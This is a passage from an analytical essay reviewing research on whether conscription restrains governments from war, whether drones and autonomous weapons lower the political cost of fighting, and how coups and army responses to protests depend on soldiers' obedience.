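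It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. Men with low numbers still thought worse of the war in 1997, according to The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal*. *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (Green, Davenport and Hanson, 2018) surveyed men who had faced the lotteries and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of attitudes by 2014–2016. But a draft could restrain a government even if it changed opinion only during the war.

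### What countries with conscription have done

If governments respond to this reluctance, those with conscription should start fewer conflicts. Margulies (2024) tested this in *Drafting restraint* using data on 177 states from 1816 to 2011, with 10,781 country-years in the main analysis. Margulies measured whether a state started a militarized dispute, and in particular a forceful one, such as a seizure, attack or clash. The analysis compared each country with itself in different years, used its recruitment system from the previous year as the predictor, and controlled for factors such as democracy, alliances, recent wars and the number of neighbours.

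Conscription by itself was associated with a 1.6 percentage point increase in the estimated yearly probability of starting a forceful dispute, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger armies were clearly associated with more disputes, with the probability about 2.3 points higher for each additional percentage point of the population in uniform.

Margulies then allowed the effect of a draft to depend on the size of the army. The resulting estimate, in percentage points, is roughly

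effect of a draft = 4.5 − 5.7 × participation rate

When 0.5% of the population is serving in the military, a draft raises the chance of a forceful dispute by about 1.7 percentage points. The effect reaches zero when about 0.8% is serving, and above that a draft lowers the chance. But conscript and volunteer armies do not clearly differ until about 4% of the population is serving.

A slightly different version of the model predicts the same reversal for the United States under the conditions of 2011, when about 0.5% of the population was serving. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

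| Share of Americans serving | Yearly chance with volunteers | Yearly chance with a draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 22% (10–34%) | 24.5% (12–37%) |
| 1% | 26.7% (13–40%) | 25.2% (12–38%) |

The differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty. The model predicts clear restraint only when a draft comes with a far larger army, and few countries have ever had one that large. The average participation rate in the data is below 1%, and in more than 97% of country-years it is no higher than 3%.

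Even the restraint above 4% is doubtful, because it depends on a comparison with volunteer armies, and very few countries with volunteer armies had participation that high. Their participation rose above 3% in only 23 country-years, compared with more than 300 for countries with conscription. Above 4%, the only state with a volunteer army that started a dispute was Britain in 1915, which was already fighting the First World War. Among countries with conscription, those with larger armies still started more disputes, so the result doesn't mean that a mass army makes a country more peaceful.

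In the raw counts, countries with conscription and participation rates in the top 5% started about 34 forceful disputes per 100 country-years. Other countries with conscription started about 13, and countries with volunteer armies of normal size about 11.

Margulies found no restraint in democracies either, where Kant's argument should work best because voters can punish a leader for an unpopular war. Conscription there was associated with starting more disputes of any kind, including mere threats.

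### Dangerous neighbours and small clashes

Conscription may impose some restraint that these figures don't show, because danger can lead a state both to draft its citizens and to fight. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) found in *Determinants of Military Conscription* that states at war or in rivalries are more likely to have a draft. Israel started an average of 1.13 forceful disputes a year, compared with 0.16 for all countries. It has a large conscript army because it has had hostile neighbours, and it might have fought as often or more with a volunteer army.

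Comparing a country with itself over time removes the effect of permanent dangers, but not of dangers that grow or fade. Margulies accepts that these changing dangers make restraint harder to find, but still concludes that the results should "put to rest" the idea that any form of conscription burdens the population enough to restrain its leaders. That conclusion is a little strong, because the main estimate, taken at face value, is consistent with a draft reducing the yearly chance of a forceful dispute by up to about one percentage point. If rising danger has hidden part of the effect, the true reduction could be larger.

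Most disputes are also much smaller than the wars people imagine when they answer surveys. A government can seize a fishing boat or shell a border post without calling anyone up. Conscription could therefore make leaders more careful about large wars without affecting the number of small clashes. This is hard to test because large wars between states are so rare.

### Why earlier studies disagree

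Choi and James (2003), in *No Professional Soldiers, No Militarized Interstate Disputes?*, found that conscript armies were associated with more disputes between 1886 and 1992. One would expect the opposite if professional standing armies caused wars. But Choi and James measured involvement in disputes, which includes being attacked, and a country that expects an attack has good reason to introduce a draft.

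A later study, *Civil—Military Structure, Political Communication, and the Democratic Peace* (Choi and James 2008), compared pairs of states and found that war was less likely to begin if both had conscription. Margulies objects that this doesn't test whether voters restrain their own government. If French families' fear for their sons restrained France, it should do so against every enemy, whether or not that enemy had a draft. If France is cautious only towards other countries with conscription, it is probably because those countries could keep fighting for a long time. The finding is therefore better evidence of deterrence between armies than of restraint by public opinion.

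Pickering (2011), in *Dangerous Drafts?*, studied 166 individual states from 1946 to 2001. Those with conscription were significantly more likely to use force abroad against other states and against rebels or terrorists, but not to send humanitarian missions. This fits the idea that threats to a country lead it both to adopt conscription and to fight, since humanitarian missions usually have little to do with such threats.

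*Military Conscription and Armed Conflicts* (Crain and Crain, 2023) provides the clearest contrary result. The study covered 200 countries from 1980 to 2018 and concluded that conscription reduces the likelihood of armed conflict by about 50%. It counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in which a country took part, including civil wars, so it did not measure decisions to attack other states.

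The 50% figure also looks like a miscalculation. It comes from a coefficient of −0.0004 which, unless the variable has an unusual scale, would reduce the odds of conflict by only 0.04%. Crain and Crain seem to have used the formula that turns log-odds into a probability, which gives almost exactly 50% for any coefficient close to zero:

1 / (1 + e^0.0004) ≈ 0.4999

Another of their models has a coefficient of −0.79, which does imply about 55% lower odds of conflict with conscription. The association in their data is therefore sizeable, but it is weak evidence that conscription lowered the odds of conflict or restrained governments from starting wars.

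### How governments can fight despite an unpopular draft

A draft can be unpopular and still leave most influential families alone. During the Vietnam War, more than 57% of eligible American men legally avoided military service, and only about a fifth of the draft-age people who served were draftees. Black men were far less likely than others to get deferments. Kuziemko (2010), in *Did the Vietnam Draft Increase Human Capital Dispersion?*, found that a bad lottery number made white men more likely to attend college the following year, but Black and low-income men less likely to. Some men with no hope of college turned to crime, which could make them look unfit for service.

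Many drafts are also too small to worry most voters. In 2019 figures that Margulies cites, each new group of conscripts enlarged Denmark's army by about half, yet the state conscripted only 6.5% of the men in each age group. A government can also keep its conscripts at home. France still had a draft in 1991 but fought the Gulf War with professional soldiers.

A small draft may even increase support for a war by making it cheaper for everyone else. Warren (2010), in *Volunteer Militaries, The Draft, and Support for War*, showed this with a model in which a volunteer army has to pay enough to attract the soldiers it needs. If every citizen pays an equal share of the cost, a civilian supports the war only if

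benefit from the war ≥ share of people serving × soldiers' wage

If 1% of people must serve and it takes a wage of $60,000 to recruit them, each citizen pays $600 in tax, so someone who values the war at $300 opposes it. If the government instead drafts soldiers and pays them almost nothing, the same person supports the war unless they are among the 1% called up. People who value the war at more than $600 but would hate to fight may turn against it if drafted. The net effect on support for the war depends on how many people are in each group.

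The model leaves out parents and friends, who may care a great deal about a draftee. It also assumes that people notice what a war adds to their taxes, which they may not if the government borrows the money. But it explains how conscription can make a war politically easier even in a country where everyone dislikes the draft.

Leaders may also ignore public opinion or change it. By late 1967, more Americans thought sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake than thought it had not. The United States fought for five more years, including the two bloodiest of the war.

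### Starting a war and staying in one

Public opinion may influence a government more once a war is going badly. Before a war, leaders can promise a quick victory, and families don't know whose sons will die. After two years of fighting, the public has seen how many have died, and the government needs to call up more people to replace them. Margulies points to the French army's mutinies in the First World War and the American protests against the Vietnam War as signs that restraint may come late in a war.

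In a study of American deaths in Vietnam, Atkinson and colleagues found that a fairer draft coincided with a strategy that led to fewer deaths. Before the draft lottery, death rates were 32% higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in those with close ones, which suggests that the government was protecting the voters it most needed. After the lottery removed its ability to do this, casualties fell sharply and the gap disappeared. The gap's disappearance is good evidence that the lottery spread the risk more equally, but the overall fall in casualties is harder to attribute to the lottery because President Nixon was already withdrawing troops.

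Statistical studies of whether conscription shortens wars are inconclusive. Crain and Crain estimate that it does, but by a negligible amount in their main test. They also cite Duff, who found that wars from 1938 to 2007 lasted longer when countries had conscription. Duff's finding doesn't show that conscription prolongs wars, because long wars can also lead to conscription, as the First World War did in Britain in 1916.

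Taxes can also give people a reason to want peace. Kreps and Rao (2021), in *The Modern State*, recall the economist Adam Smith's complaint that people far from the fighting enjoyed reading about their army's exploits in the newspaper. He wanted governments to fund wars with taxes instead of loans so that people would notice the cost. Kreps and Rao argue that the American public once limited how long wars lasted because it both paid taxes for them and served in them. Their evidence is mostly about taxes, and they admit that the effect on the pace of a war is hard to determine.

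The American war in Afghanistan lasted more than 18 years with a volunteer army. Voters may have tolerated it mainly because so few Americans were dying, though many people blame its length on the lack of a draft. The war killed about 2,400 American service members, compared with about 58,000 in Vietnam. Replacing soldiers with machines could also keep American deaths low.

### How much restraint machines could remove

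Conscription no longer restrains governments with small volunteer armies, such as those of Britain and the United States, so automation cannot remove that restraint. Conscription probably does little to restrain South Korea's government either. About 0.9% of the country's population is on active duty. At that rate, the formula from Margulies's estimates puts the effect of the draft at well under one percentage point, so it gives no reason to expect South Korea to start noticeably more disputes even if machines replaced every conscript.

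The link between large armies and disputes may exist because large armies make leaders confident of winning. If so, replacing soldiers with machines would not by itself make countries more peaceful. A country that replaced half its soldiers with equally effective machines would have a lower participation rate, but its leaders would be just as confident.

Machines could remove more restraint in a long, bloody war that requires repeated call-ups. Putin's efforts to spare the Russian middle classes suggest that he fears a wider draft. That fear did not stop him from invading Ukraine, but it may yet limit how long he can keep fighting. A ruler who could replace dead soldiers with machines would not have to choose between a wider draft and ending the war.

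Taxes and debt would still give people a reason to object, but the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that this reason is weak for voters who pay little toward expensive weapons.

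## Whether unmanned forces make governments readier to fight

Unmanned forces probably make governments readier to use limited force against opponents who can't easily hit back. It is much less clear that they make large wars more likely. Aircraft, borrowing and volunteer armies had already spared most voters in rich countries the burden of small wars before armed drones arrived.

### Voters who pay less than their share

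Kant expected citizens to be cautious about starting a war that they would have to fight and pay for. Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that in a rich democracy, the voter who decides elections may bear very little of that burden. In his theory this is the median voter, whose income is in the middle of the range. Replacing soldiers with equipment reduces deaths but increases spending, and if the rich pay most of the taxes, the median voter pays less than an equal share of that spending. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take bigger risks when someone else will cover the losses.

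Suppose everyone pays the same percentage of their income in tax. A war then costs the median voter

(median income / average income) × money spent per person + value of the personal risk

The personal risk is the chance that the voter or their family will be killed or injured, expressed in money. The table uses invented figures for the same war fought in two ways.

| | Mostly soldiers | Mostly machines |
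| --- | --- | --- |
| Money spent per person | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Value of the personal risk | $6,000 | $500 |
| **Average cost per person** | **$11,000** | **$12,500** |
| Cost to a median voter with 40% of the average income | $8,000 | $5,300 |
| Cost to a median voter with 80% of the average income | $10,000 | $10,100 |

If winning is worth $7,000 to each voter, the war costs the country more than winning is worth whether it uses soldiers or machines, and the loss is slightly larger with machines. But in the unequal country, where the median voter has 40% of the average income, that voter opposes the war with soldiers and supports it with machines. In the more equal country, the median voter opposes it either way. Inequality therefore strengthens the effect, as Caverley argues.

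Some of his evidence is only suggestive. Democracies took part in less than 15% of new international military interventions between 1960 and 1989, and in 43% of new conflicts from 2000 to 2009. But the number of democracies also rose considerably, so individual democracies may not have become more aggressive.

His critics doubt that voters have this much influence. In a set of reviews of the book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), David Lake points out that the underlying tax model has done poorly in studies of other policies. Ordinary people pay payroll and consumption taxes, and the rich can protect themselves through campaign donations or by threatening to move their money abroad. Elizabeth Saunders adds that the median voter pays little attention to foreign policy, which leaves leaders free to decide for themselves.

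Scheve and Stasavage found that mass mobilization drove up inheritance taxes. A war fought by machines would give voters less reason to demand such taxes, so the median voter might pay more of the war's cost than Caverley expects.

Lake also thinks autocracies are probably more aggressive still. An autocrat can tax the poor or force them into the army while wealthy supporters take most of the gains. If so, machines may change an autocrat's decisions less than a democracy's, because the autocrat already makes other people bear the burden of war. They would matter more to an autocrat who was running out of people to send, as Putin may be.

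### Why cheap wars might settle little

Gartzke also expects states to fight more often when they lose less by fighting, but his argument doesn't depend on taxes or elections. He starts from the fact that most wars end in a settlement, which both sides would be better off agreeing to without fighting. They sometimes fail to agree because they have different views of who would win, and neither can trust what the other says about its strength, since each could gain by bluffing.

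Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points to each. The attacker thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while the defender puts the attacker's chance at 60%. If fighting would cost the attacker 15 points and the defender 10, the attacker will accept any offer above 55 (70 − 15). The defender will give up as much as 70 (60 + 10), so they can make a deal. If machines cut the costs to 3 and 2, the attacker demands at least 67 and the defender offers at most 62, so they fight. Lower costs lead to war in this example only because the two sides disagree about the attacker's chance of winning. If both put it at 60%, they could still make a deal.

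Gartzke then argues that fighting reveals less when each side risks less. A battle between robots can show whose robots are better, but it gives little evidence of how much either government would sacrifice to win. A government that sends only machines may care so little about the dispute that it would not have fought if people had to die.

Fighting with robots instead of soldiers also settles less, because the loser can refuse to give in, build more robots and try again. In 1991, bombing wrecked several of Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not persuade him to leave Kuwait, and it took a ground offensive to drive his army out. Gartzke thinks robot battles could settle minor disputes, where the loser would rather make a small concession than go on fighting, but not disputes that matter greatly to both sides.

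Finally, if an opponent wants to make the war painful but has no soldiers within reach on the battlefield, the remaining targets are leaders, supply workers, allies and civilians. Gartzke's best historical example is the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan. Britain and the United States had invested in bombers partly to avoid the losses of trench warfare, and planned to hit military targets precisely. When precision proved impractical, they bombed cities and killed very large numbers of civilians.

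He is less convincing about how well this works on a country with little at stake. He cites Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans in one battle persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. But Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe research showing that American support for the mission had already dropped before that battle. Killing civilians can also provoke a country to fight rather than withdraw. Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001 led the United States to invade Afghanistan.

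### Threats that are cheap to carry out

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that a government can make a threat believable without risking something valuable. If a threat is very expensive to carry out, the target may reasonably doubt that the government will keep it up for long. Drones let a government sustain an attack for years, punish particular people with near certainty, and fight much more cheaply than its opponent. Zegart's survey of 259 foreign military officers found that they thought costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed.

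How well Zegart's argument answers Gartzke depends on the threat. Drones make a threat to bomb an opponent's bases indefinitely more believable, because no pilots are at risk. They don't do the same for a threat to invade, because using drones doesn't show that a government would accept the casualties of an invasion. The argument also works best against a target without similar drones, since a target that has them can make the same threat in return.

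If she is right, drones could reduce wars while increasing coercion. Weaker states would more often give in before anyone fired, and a count of conflicts would make the world look more peaceful than it was.

### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. This time Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions.

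*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) introduces a theory in which drones make clashes more common but less likely to escalate. Leaders send drones on missions for which they would not risk a crew. If the enemy destroys a drone, the leaders have no deaths to avenge and can even pretend that nothing happened. Drones may also calm a crisis by showing each side what the other is really doing.

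The two Turkish cases also differ in that a jet is worth more than a small drone and is harder to disown. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran survey experiments on the public and on military personnel, and wargames in which military teams faced the same crisis with either crewed or uncrewed aircraft. These experiments, along with studies of American flights during the Cold War and Israeli drone operations, support both parts of the theory.

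In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The lack of a crew seems to have mattered, but this later case only just fits the same pattern, because the United States still came close to attacking.

Drones' effect on the risk of war depends on how much more common they make clashes. Suppose two rivals have ten clashes a year, each with a 2% chance of leading to war. Their yearly risk of war is about 18%. If drones triple the number of clashes but cut the chance per clash to 0.5%, the risk falls to 14%. If clashes increase sixfold with the same 0.5% chance, the risk rises to 26%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so Lin-Greenberg's findings are better evidence about what happens in a single crisis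 than about the total number of wars.

### Experiments on drones and public support

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether Americans support an attack more readily if drones carry it out. They showed people a news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, and varied whether the United States would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, the odds that someone gave the attack the strongest possible support were 28% lower if it used paratroopers rather than drones. If 40% strongly supported the drone attack, about 32% would strongly support the ground attack. The gap was somewhat larger in a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online.

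In both samples, drones had no clear advantage over crewed aircraft. Americans were used to fighting enemies who could rarely shoot down a plane, so removing the pilot made little difference to them. They expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they saw drones, crewed aircraft and ground troops as about equally likely to succeed or to kill civilians. Concern for American soldiers therefore seems to explain the preference for drones over troops.

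Another of their experiments tested for moral hazard. About 1,150 people read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, with the method of attack varying between readers. Half were told that alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, would probably work, and half that they probably would not. If drones made people careless about using force, good alternatives should have mattered less to those who read about drones. But good alternatives reduced support for every kind of attack, by between 10 and 20%. The reduction was slightly smaller for drones than for ground troops, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With fewer than 400 people reading about each method, the experiment would have missed a modest amount of moral hazard. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that drones make voters indifferent to such alternatives.

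Even the preference for drones over troops may come from people's guesses about why a government chose drones, for instance that the area is especially dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the test three times but told people that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the attack was then no different for drones than for ground troops. This result is a good reason to treat the gap in the earlier study, which Walsh also worked on, as an upper estimate.

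Precise weapons may also make the public less tolerant of civilian deaths. Walsh and Schulzke found that when an attack killed civilians, people felt more regret if they had expected a precise weapon to prevent such deaths, even though the number killed was the same. Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, found that expected civilian casualties influenced Americans' support for a strike more than the strike's effectiveness or the type of weapon did. A government that promises a war with few civilian deaths could therefore lose support quickly if many civilians die.

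*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reviews work on autonomous weapons and notes two limitations of most of these experiments. They mainly question Americans, and they often use terrorists as the target, which may raise approval. In a 2015 experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 61% of Americans supported autonomous weapons that would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, but only 41% supported weapons that were for attacking and worked no better. Supporting a weapon is also different from supporting a war. *AI on the Battlefield?*, based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, finds that people with favourable views of militarism are more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons. These people may already have been readier to use force.

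Leaders' behaviour gives more reason for concern than public opinion does. Barack Obama won office promising to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, then greatly increased the drone strikes begun under George W. Bush. Congress objected little under either president. Neither president would probably have sent ground troops into Pakistan hundreds of times. Some of the strikes may have replaced raids by crewed aircraft or cruise missiles, but many probably would not have happened without drones.

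### A model of robot war and a survey of Russians

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, studies autonomous weapons in a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It uses game theory to work out each side's best choice given what the other might do, and finds that the weapons could make war more likely by improving a country's chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would make an attack only slightly more attractive.

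The dissertation also suggests that lowering some of the costs of war can prevent one. It advises the United States to make mobilizing its forces cheaper and to improve its chances of winning, rather than make the fighting itself cheaper, because a rival is less likely to attack a third country if it believes the United States will defend that country. Equally good robots could therefore affect peace differently, depending on whether they make it easier to defend an ally or to attack a neighbour.

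The dissertation's survey found that robotic technology had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for a military intervention. Moral arguments influenced support the most. The survey is useful because it comes from an autocracy and so doesn't share the American bias of most other experiments. But Russians have good reason to be careful when pollsters ask about military intervention, which could hide an effect. Public support is also a weaker constraint on Putin than on an elected leader. The survey doesn't test the model's first two mechanisms, which don't depend on public opinion.

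### Older ways of sparing voters

Governments have many other ways to keep a war from troubling voters:

| Method | Who bears the cost instead | What voters may still notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowing | Future taxpayers | Deaths, and sometimes inflation |
| Contractors and foreign recruits | People whose deaths get little attention at home | The bill |
| Well-paid volunteers | A small number of military families | The bill, and deaths if there are many |
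| Crewed aircraft and missiles | Mostly the people being bombed | The bill, and occasional losses of aircrew |
| Unmanned forces | Mostly the people under attack | The bill, and any retaliation |

France combined several of these methods in Algeria in the 1950s. According to Caverley, troop numbers rose two and a half times between 1955 and 1957 while spending rose about eightfold, so spending per soldier roughly tripled. France sent conscripts, but exemptions spared most of the middle class, and local recruits made up 90% of the units that pacified the countryside. In September 1957, 51% of French people called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9% called it the most important problem for themselves and their families.

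American polls suggest that voters can feel unaffected by a war even when there is a draft. In 1967 only 44% of Americans said the Vietnam War had affected their personal lives, and more of them mentioned inflation than casualties. In March 2006, at a low point in the Iraq War, which was fought by an all-volunteer army, 39% reported a negative effect on themselves. The questions differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show that ending the draft made a large difference.

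Automation therefore adds little to a government's freedom to fight small wars from the air. Crewed aircraft already keep casualties very low against a weak enemy, and Walsh and Schulzke's respondents saw no great difference between crewed and unmanned aircraft. Automation could add much more where a government now has to send infantry or replace heavy losses for years. Borrowing can delay paying for such a war, and using contractors can make some of the deaths less visible, but neither provides hundreds of thousands of new soldiers. Robots might take the place of those soldiers, though the robots in Ukraine can't yet hold ground without infantry.

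Automation may also leave the public knowing less about what happens in wars abroad. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian officials will find it harder to learn about war crimes. Soldiers can describe a massacre when they come home, as several did after Vietnam, but the government decides who sees a drone's recording, even if it is more detailed than any witness's account.

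### When both sides have machines

Nearly all the evidence that drones make force easier to use comes from one-sided conflicts. Militants in Yemen tried to bring down airliners bound for the United States, but neither they nor militants in Pakistan could retaliate against American drone strikes with similar weapons. When both sides have machines, each can attack the other's factories and cities, which brings back some of the losses that automation removed from the battlefield. The war in Ukraine has involved more drones than any earlier war, and it has still killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

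The RAND model's first mechanism also mostly cancels out between equals, because better robots raise one country's chance of winning only by lowering its opponent's. But both governments could believe they had gained an advantage, especially if neither had used its new machines in a real war. In the earlier example, the attacker and the defender fought because their estimates of the attacker's chance of winning differed by ten percentage points. Secret, fast-changing software could widen such disagreements, since a government can count an enemy's tanks in satellite photographs but can't see how well the enemy's drones will work together.

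Automation is most likely to make two well-armed states readier to use force in small clashes. Gartzke expects rivals to harass each other with machines almost continuously, each daring the other to risk a larger fight. Lin-Greenberg's evidence suggests that most such incidents will not escalate as long as only machines are lost. States would be much less restrained if a drone hit a crewed ship or a border post by mistake.

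## How far rulers depend on soldiers' willingness to obey

A government that fights abroad with drones may not need to ask much of its public, but a ruler facing a coup or a crowd at home has so far always needed armed people to obey. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) found that in about half of the worst protest crises dictators faced between 1946 and 2014, the army either refused to crush the protests or removed the dictator. Officers usually made that decision. Conscripts have been a much less reliable safeguard against repression than their reputation suggests, though officers sometimes hold back because they doubt their soldiers will follow orders.

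### Why a strong army endangers its own ruler

An army that can protect a ruler from enemies can usually remove the ruler too. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite research showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. In their model, a ruler decides how strong an army to give a general, who then chooses between loyalty and a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards has to face an outside enemy, which could be a foreign state or a rebellion. The general stays loyal if

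p ≤ b + c/q

Here p is the chance that a coup would succeed, and q is the chance that the army would defeat the outside enemy. The general's benefit from the current ruler is b, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country), and c is the cost of attempting a coup.

Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, and the army is three times as strong as the ruler's own guards, which gives a coup a 75% chance of success. With no outside enemy, q is 1 and the general stays loyal only if a coup's chance of success is 60% or less, so he attempts one. If the enemy is so dangerous that the army has only a 40% chance of beating it, q is 0.4, the limit rises to 75% and he stays loyal. He would be certain to suffer the losses of a coup, but the enemy would probably soon take what he had gained.

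McMahon and Slantchev argue that coups happen because generals know more about the enemy than rulers do. A ruler who overestimates the threat builds a powerful army, and a general who knows the enemy is weak can safely turn it on the ruler. A ruler can avoid this by keeping the army weak, but may then lose a war. Their argument reverses the usual assumption that foreign threats cause coups by forcing rulers to build strong armies.

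In Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), rich elites can allow democracy, or they can use an army to prevent it and either pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal or underpay them and risk a coup. That army also endangers any democracy that follows. Soldiers expect an elected government to cut the army as soon as it can, so they have little reason to believe its promises not to. A foreign threat makes those promises more believable, because the government needs the army for defence.

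Both models treat the army as a single actor, so they can't show what happens when soldiers ignore a general's order.

### What soldiers expect other soldiers to do

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people involved in coup attempts in Ghana. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argues that most officers in a coup care more about avoiding the losing side and not having to fight their colleagues than about which side they prefer. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do. An army in which nearly everyone privately prefers the government can still join the plotters if each officer thinks the rest are about to.

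Coup plotters rush to seize radio and television stations, which have little military value, because a confident broadcast lets them claim to every officer that the coup has succeeded. Each officer also knows that the others have heard the same claim. If they believe it, the coup does succeed. Street protests can have a similar effect, since they show how unpopular a government is. Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, studied coups from 1951 to 2005 and argue that protests make it easier for plotters to coordinate.

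A government can use broadcasts too, as France did during the generals' putsch in Algiers in 1961. On the night of 21 April, retired generals who opposed President Charles de Gaulle's plans for Algerian independence seized the city. Their main force was a Foreign Legion parachute regiment of professional soldiers. But most of the more than 400,000 French troops in Algeria were conscripts, and the generals needed them to hold the country.

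On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios. Many then refused to obey rebel officers, and some blocked vehicles or locked up their officers. General Maurice Challe, the leader of the putsch, surrendered on 26 April.

The conscripts did not defeat the putsch alone. Many senior officers had waited to see who would win, and air force crews flew transport planes back to France, so the paratroopers had no easy way to reach Paris. About three-quarters of voters had backed Algerian self-determination in a referendum that January, so the conscripts knew that most people at home sided with the government. But the conscripts still made a difference, because after the broadcast a wavering colonel had to consider whether his own men would follow him, as well as which generals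 would win.

### Conscription as protection against coups

Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscription protects democracies and found no effect on coups or any other kind of democratic breakdown, so Algiers seems to have been an exception.

Coups against elected governments are rare, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Unstable democracies may also introduce conscription because they fear a coup, which would make conscription look less protective than it is. But conscript armies have overthrown elected governments many times. Argentina's did so in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and Chile's army used conscripts in the coup of 1973.

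Ingesson and colleagues suggest two reasons why conscription may not prevent a coup. First, conscripts don't necessarily oppose a coup, and those who do would have to organize a refusal inside an institution designed to prevent one. De Gaulle's broadcast gave French conscripts a signal to refuse together, but an elected leader whom the plotters have already arrested can't give that signal. Second, a conscript army also relies on many career officers, whose attitude to democracy probably matters more than how the army recruits its privates.

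### Rival forces and loyal officers

Rulers have rarely relied on conscripts to protect them. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave key posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, built second armies beside the regular one, and set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and each other. If a second army can hold out for a few hours, even without being able to defeat the regular one, a coup no longer looks certain to succeed, and undecided officers may wait.

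Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) finds that rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new force can provoke officers into attempting a coup. Algeria's first president, Ahmed Ben Bella, threatened to balance the army with popular militias, and the army overthrew him in 1965.

Coup-proofing can also make an army worse at fighting, because measures that make it harder for officers to plot together also make it harder for them to cooperate in battle. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that Iraq's army performed much better in the last years of the Iran-Iraq War, after Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on training and promotion.

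McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers gain anything by choosing incompetent generals, because a ruler who wants a weaker army can appoint a good general and give him fewer weapons, which costs less. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on talent and weapons being interchangeable. A ruler may fear a brilliant general for his popularity with the troops, which a smaller budget won't reduce.

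### When dictators send the army against protesters

An army can also bring down a ruler by doing nothing to stop an uprising. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has less reason to save the ruler.

Croissant and colleagues found 40 crises in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded that a dictator step down, the police had failed to stop it, and the dictator needed the army. The table gives their count of what the army did first and what followed.

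| The army's response | Crises | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale violence against protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused to use it, or sided with the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case unknown) |

These 40 crises were unusually dangerous for the rulers. They make up about half of the 79 peaceful campaigns that Croissant and colleagues started with, and in the others the dictator never came to need soldiers. The table also leaves out protests that never happened because people expected the army to shoot. For both reasons, it can't show how often soldiers would generally obey an order to fire.

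The same data suggest which armies are most likely to use force. The right-hand column follows from the totals.

| | Used force, where this was true | Used force, where it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler had filled key posts with loyalists | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| The ruler had a rival force to balance or watch the army | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| The army had a record of serious abuses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
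| The military led the regime | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |

With so few cases, chance could explain some of these gaps, but the contrast between the first two rows makes sense. Loyalists expect to fall with the ruler, especially if they belong to a governing ethnic or religious minority, as in Syria. An army that has lost money and status to a rival force may be glad to see the ruler go. The measures that best prevent coups may therefore protect a ruler poorly against mass protests.

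### Whether conscripts are less willing to shoot

Protesters seem to think conscripts won't fire on them. Cebul and Grewal ran a survey experiment in Algeria during the mass protests of 2019 (*Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, 2022). Reminding people that the army consisted largely of conscripts made them expect less repression and say they were more willing to protest. In data on many countries from 1945 to 2013, conscription roughly doubled the estimated likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year. It was also associated with larger protests, more defections from the security forces and more success.

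Conscripts may be more willing to use violence than protesters hope. In *Divided loyalty*, Margulies and Johnson (2025) examined whether and how soldiers responded to more than 36,000 daily protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. They found no evidence that conscription made soldiers less likely to use violence, and governments with conscription were more likely to send soldiers in. A higher military participation rate was only weakly linked to less violence.

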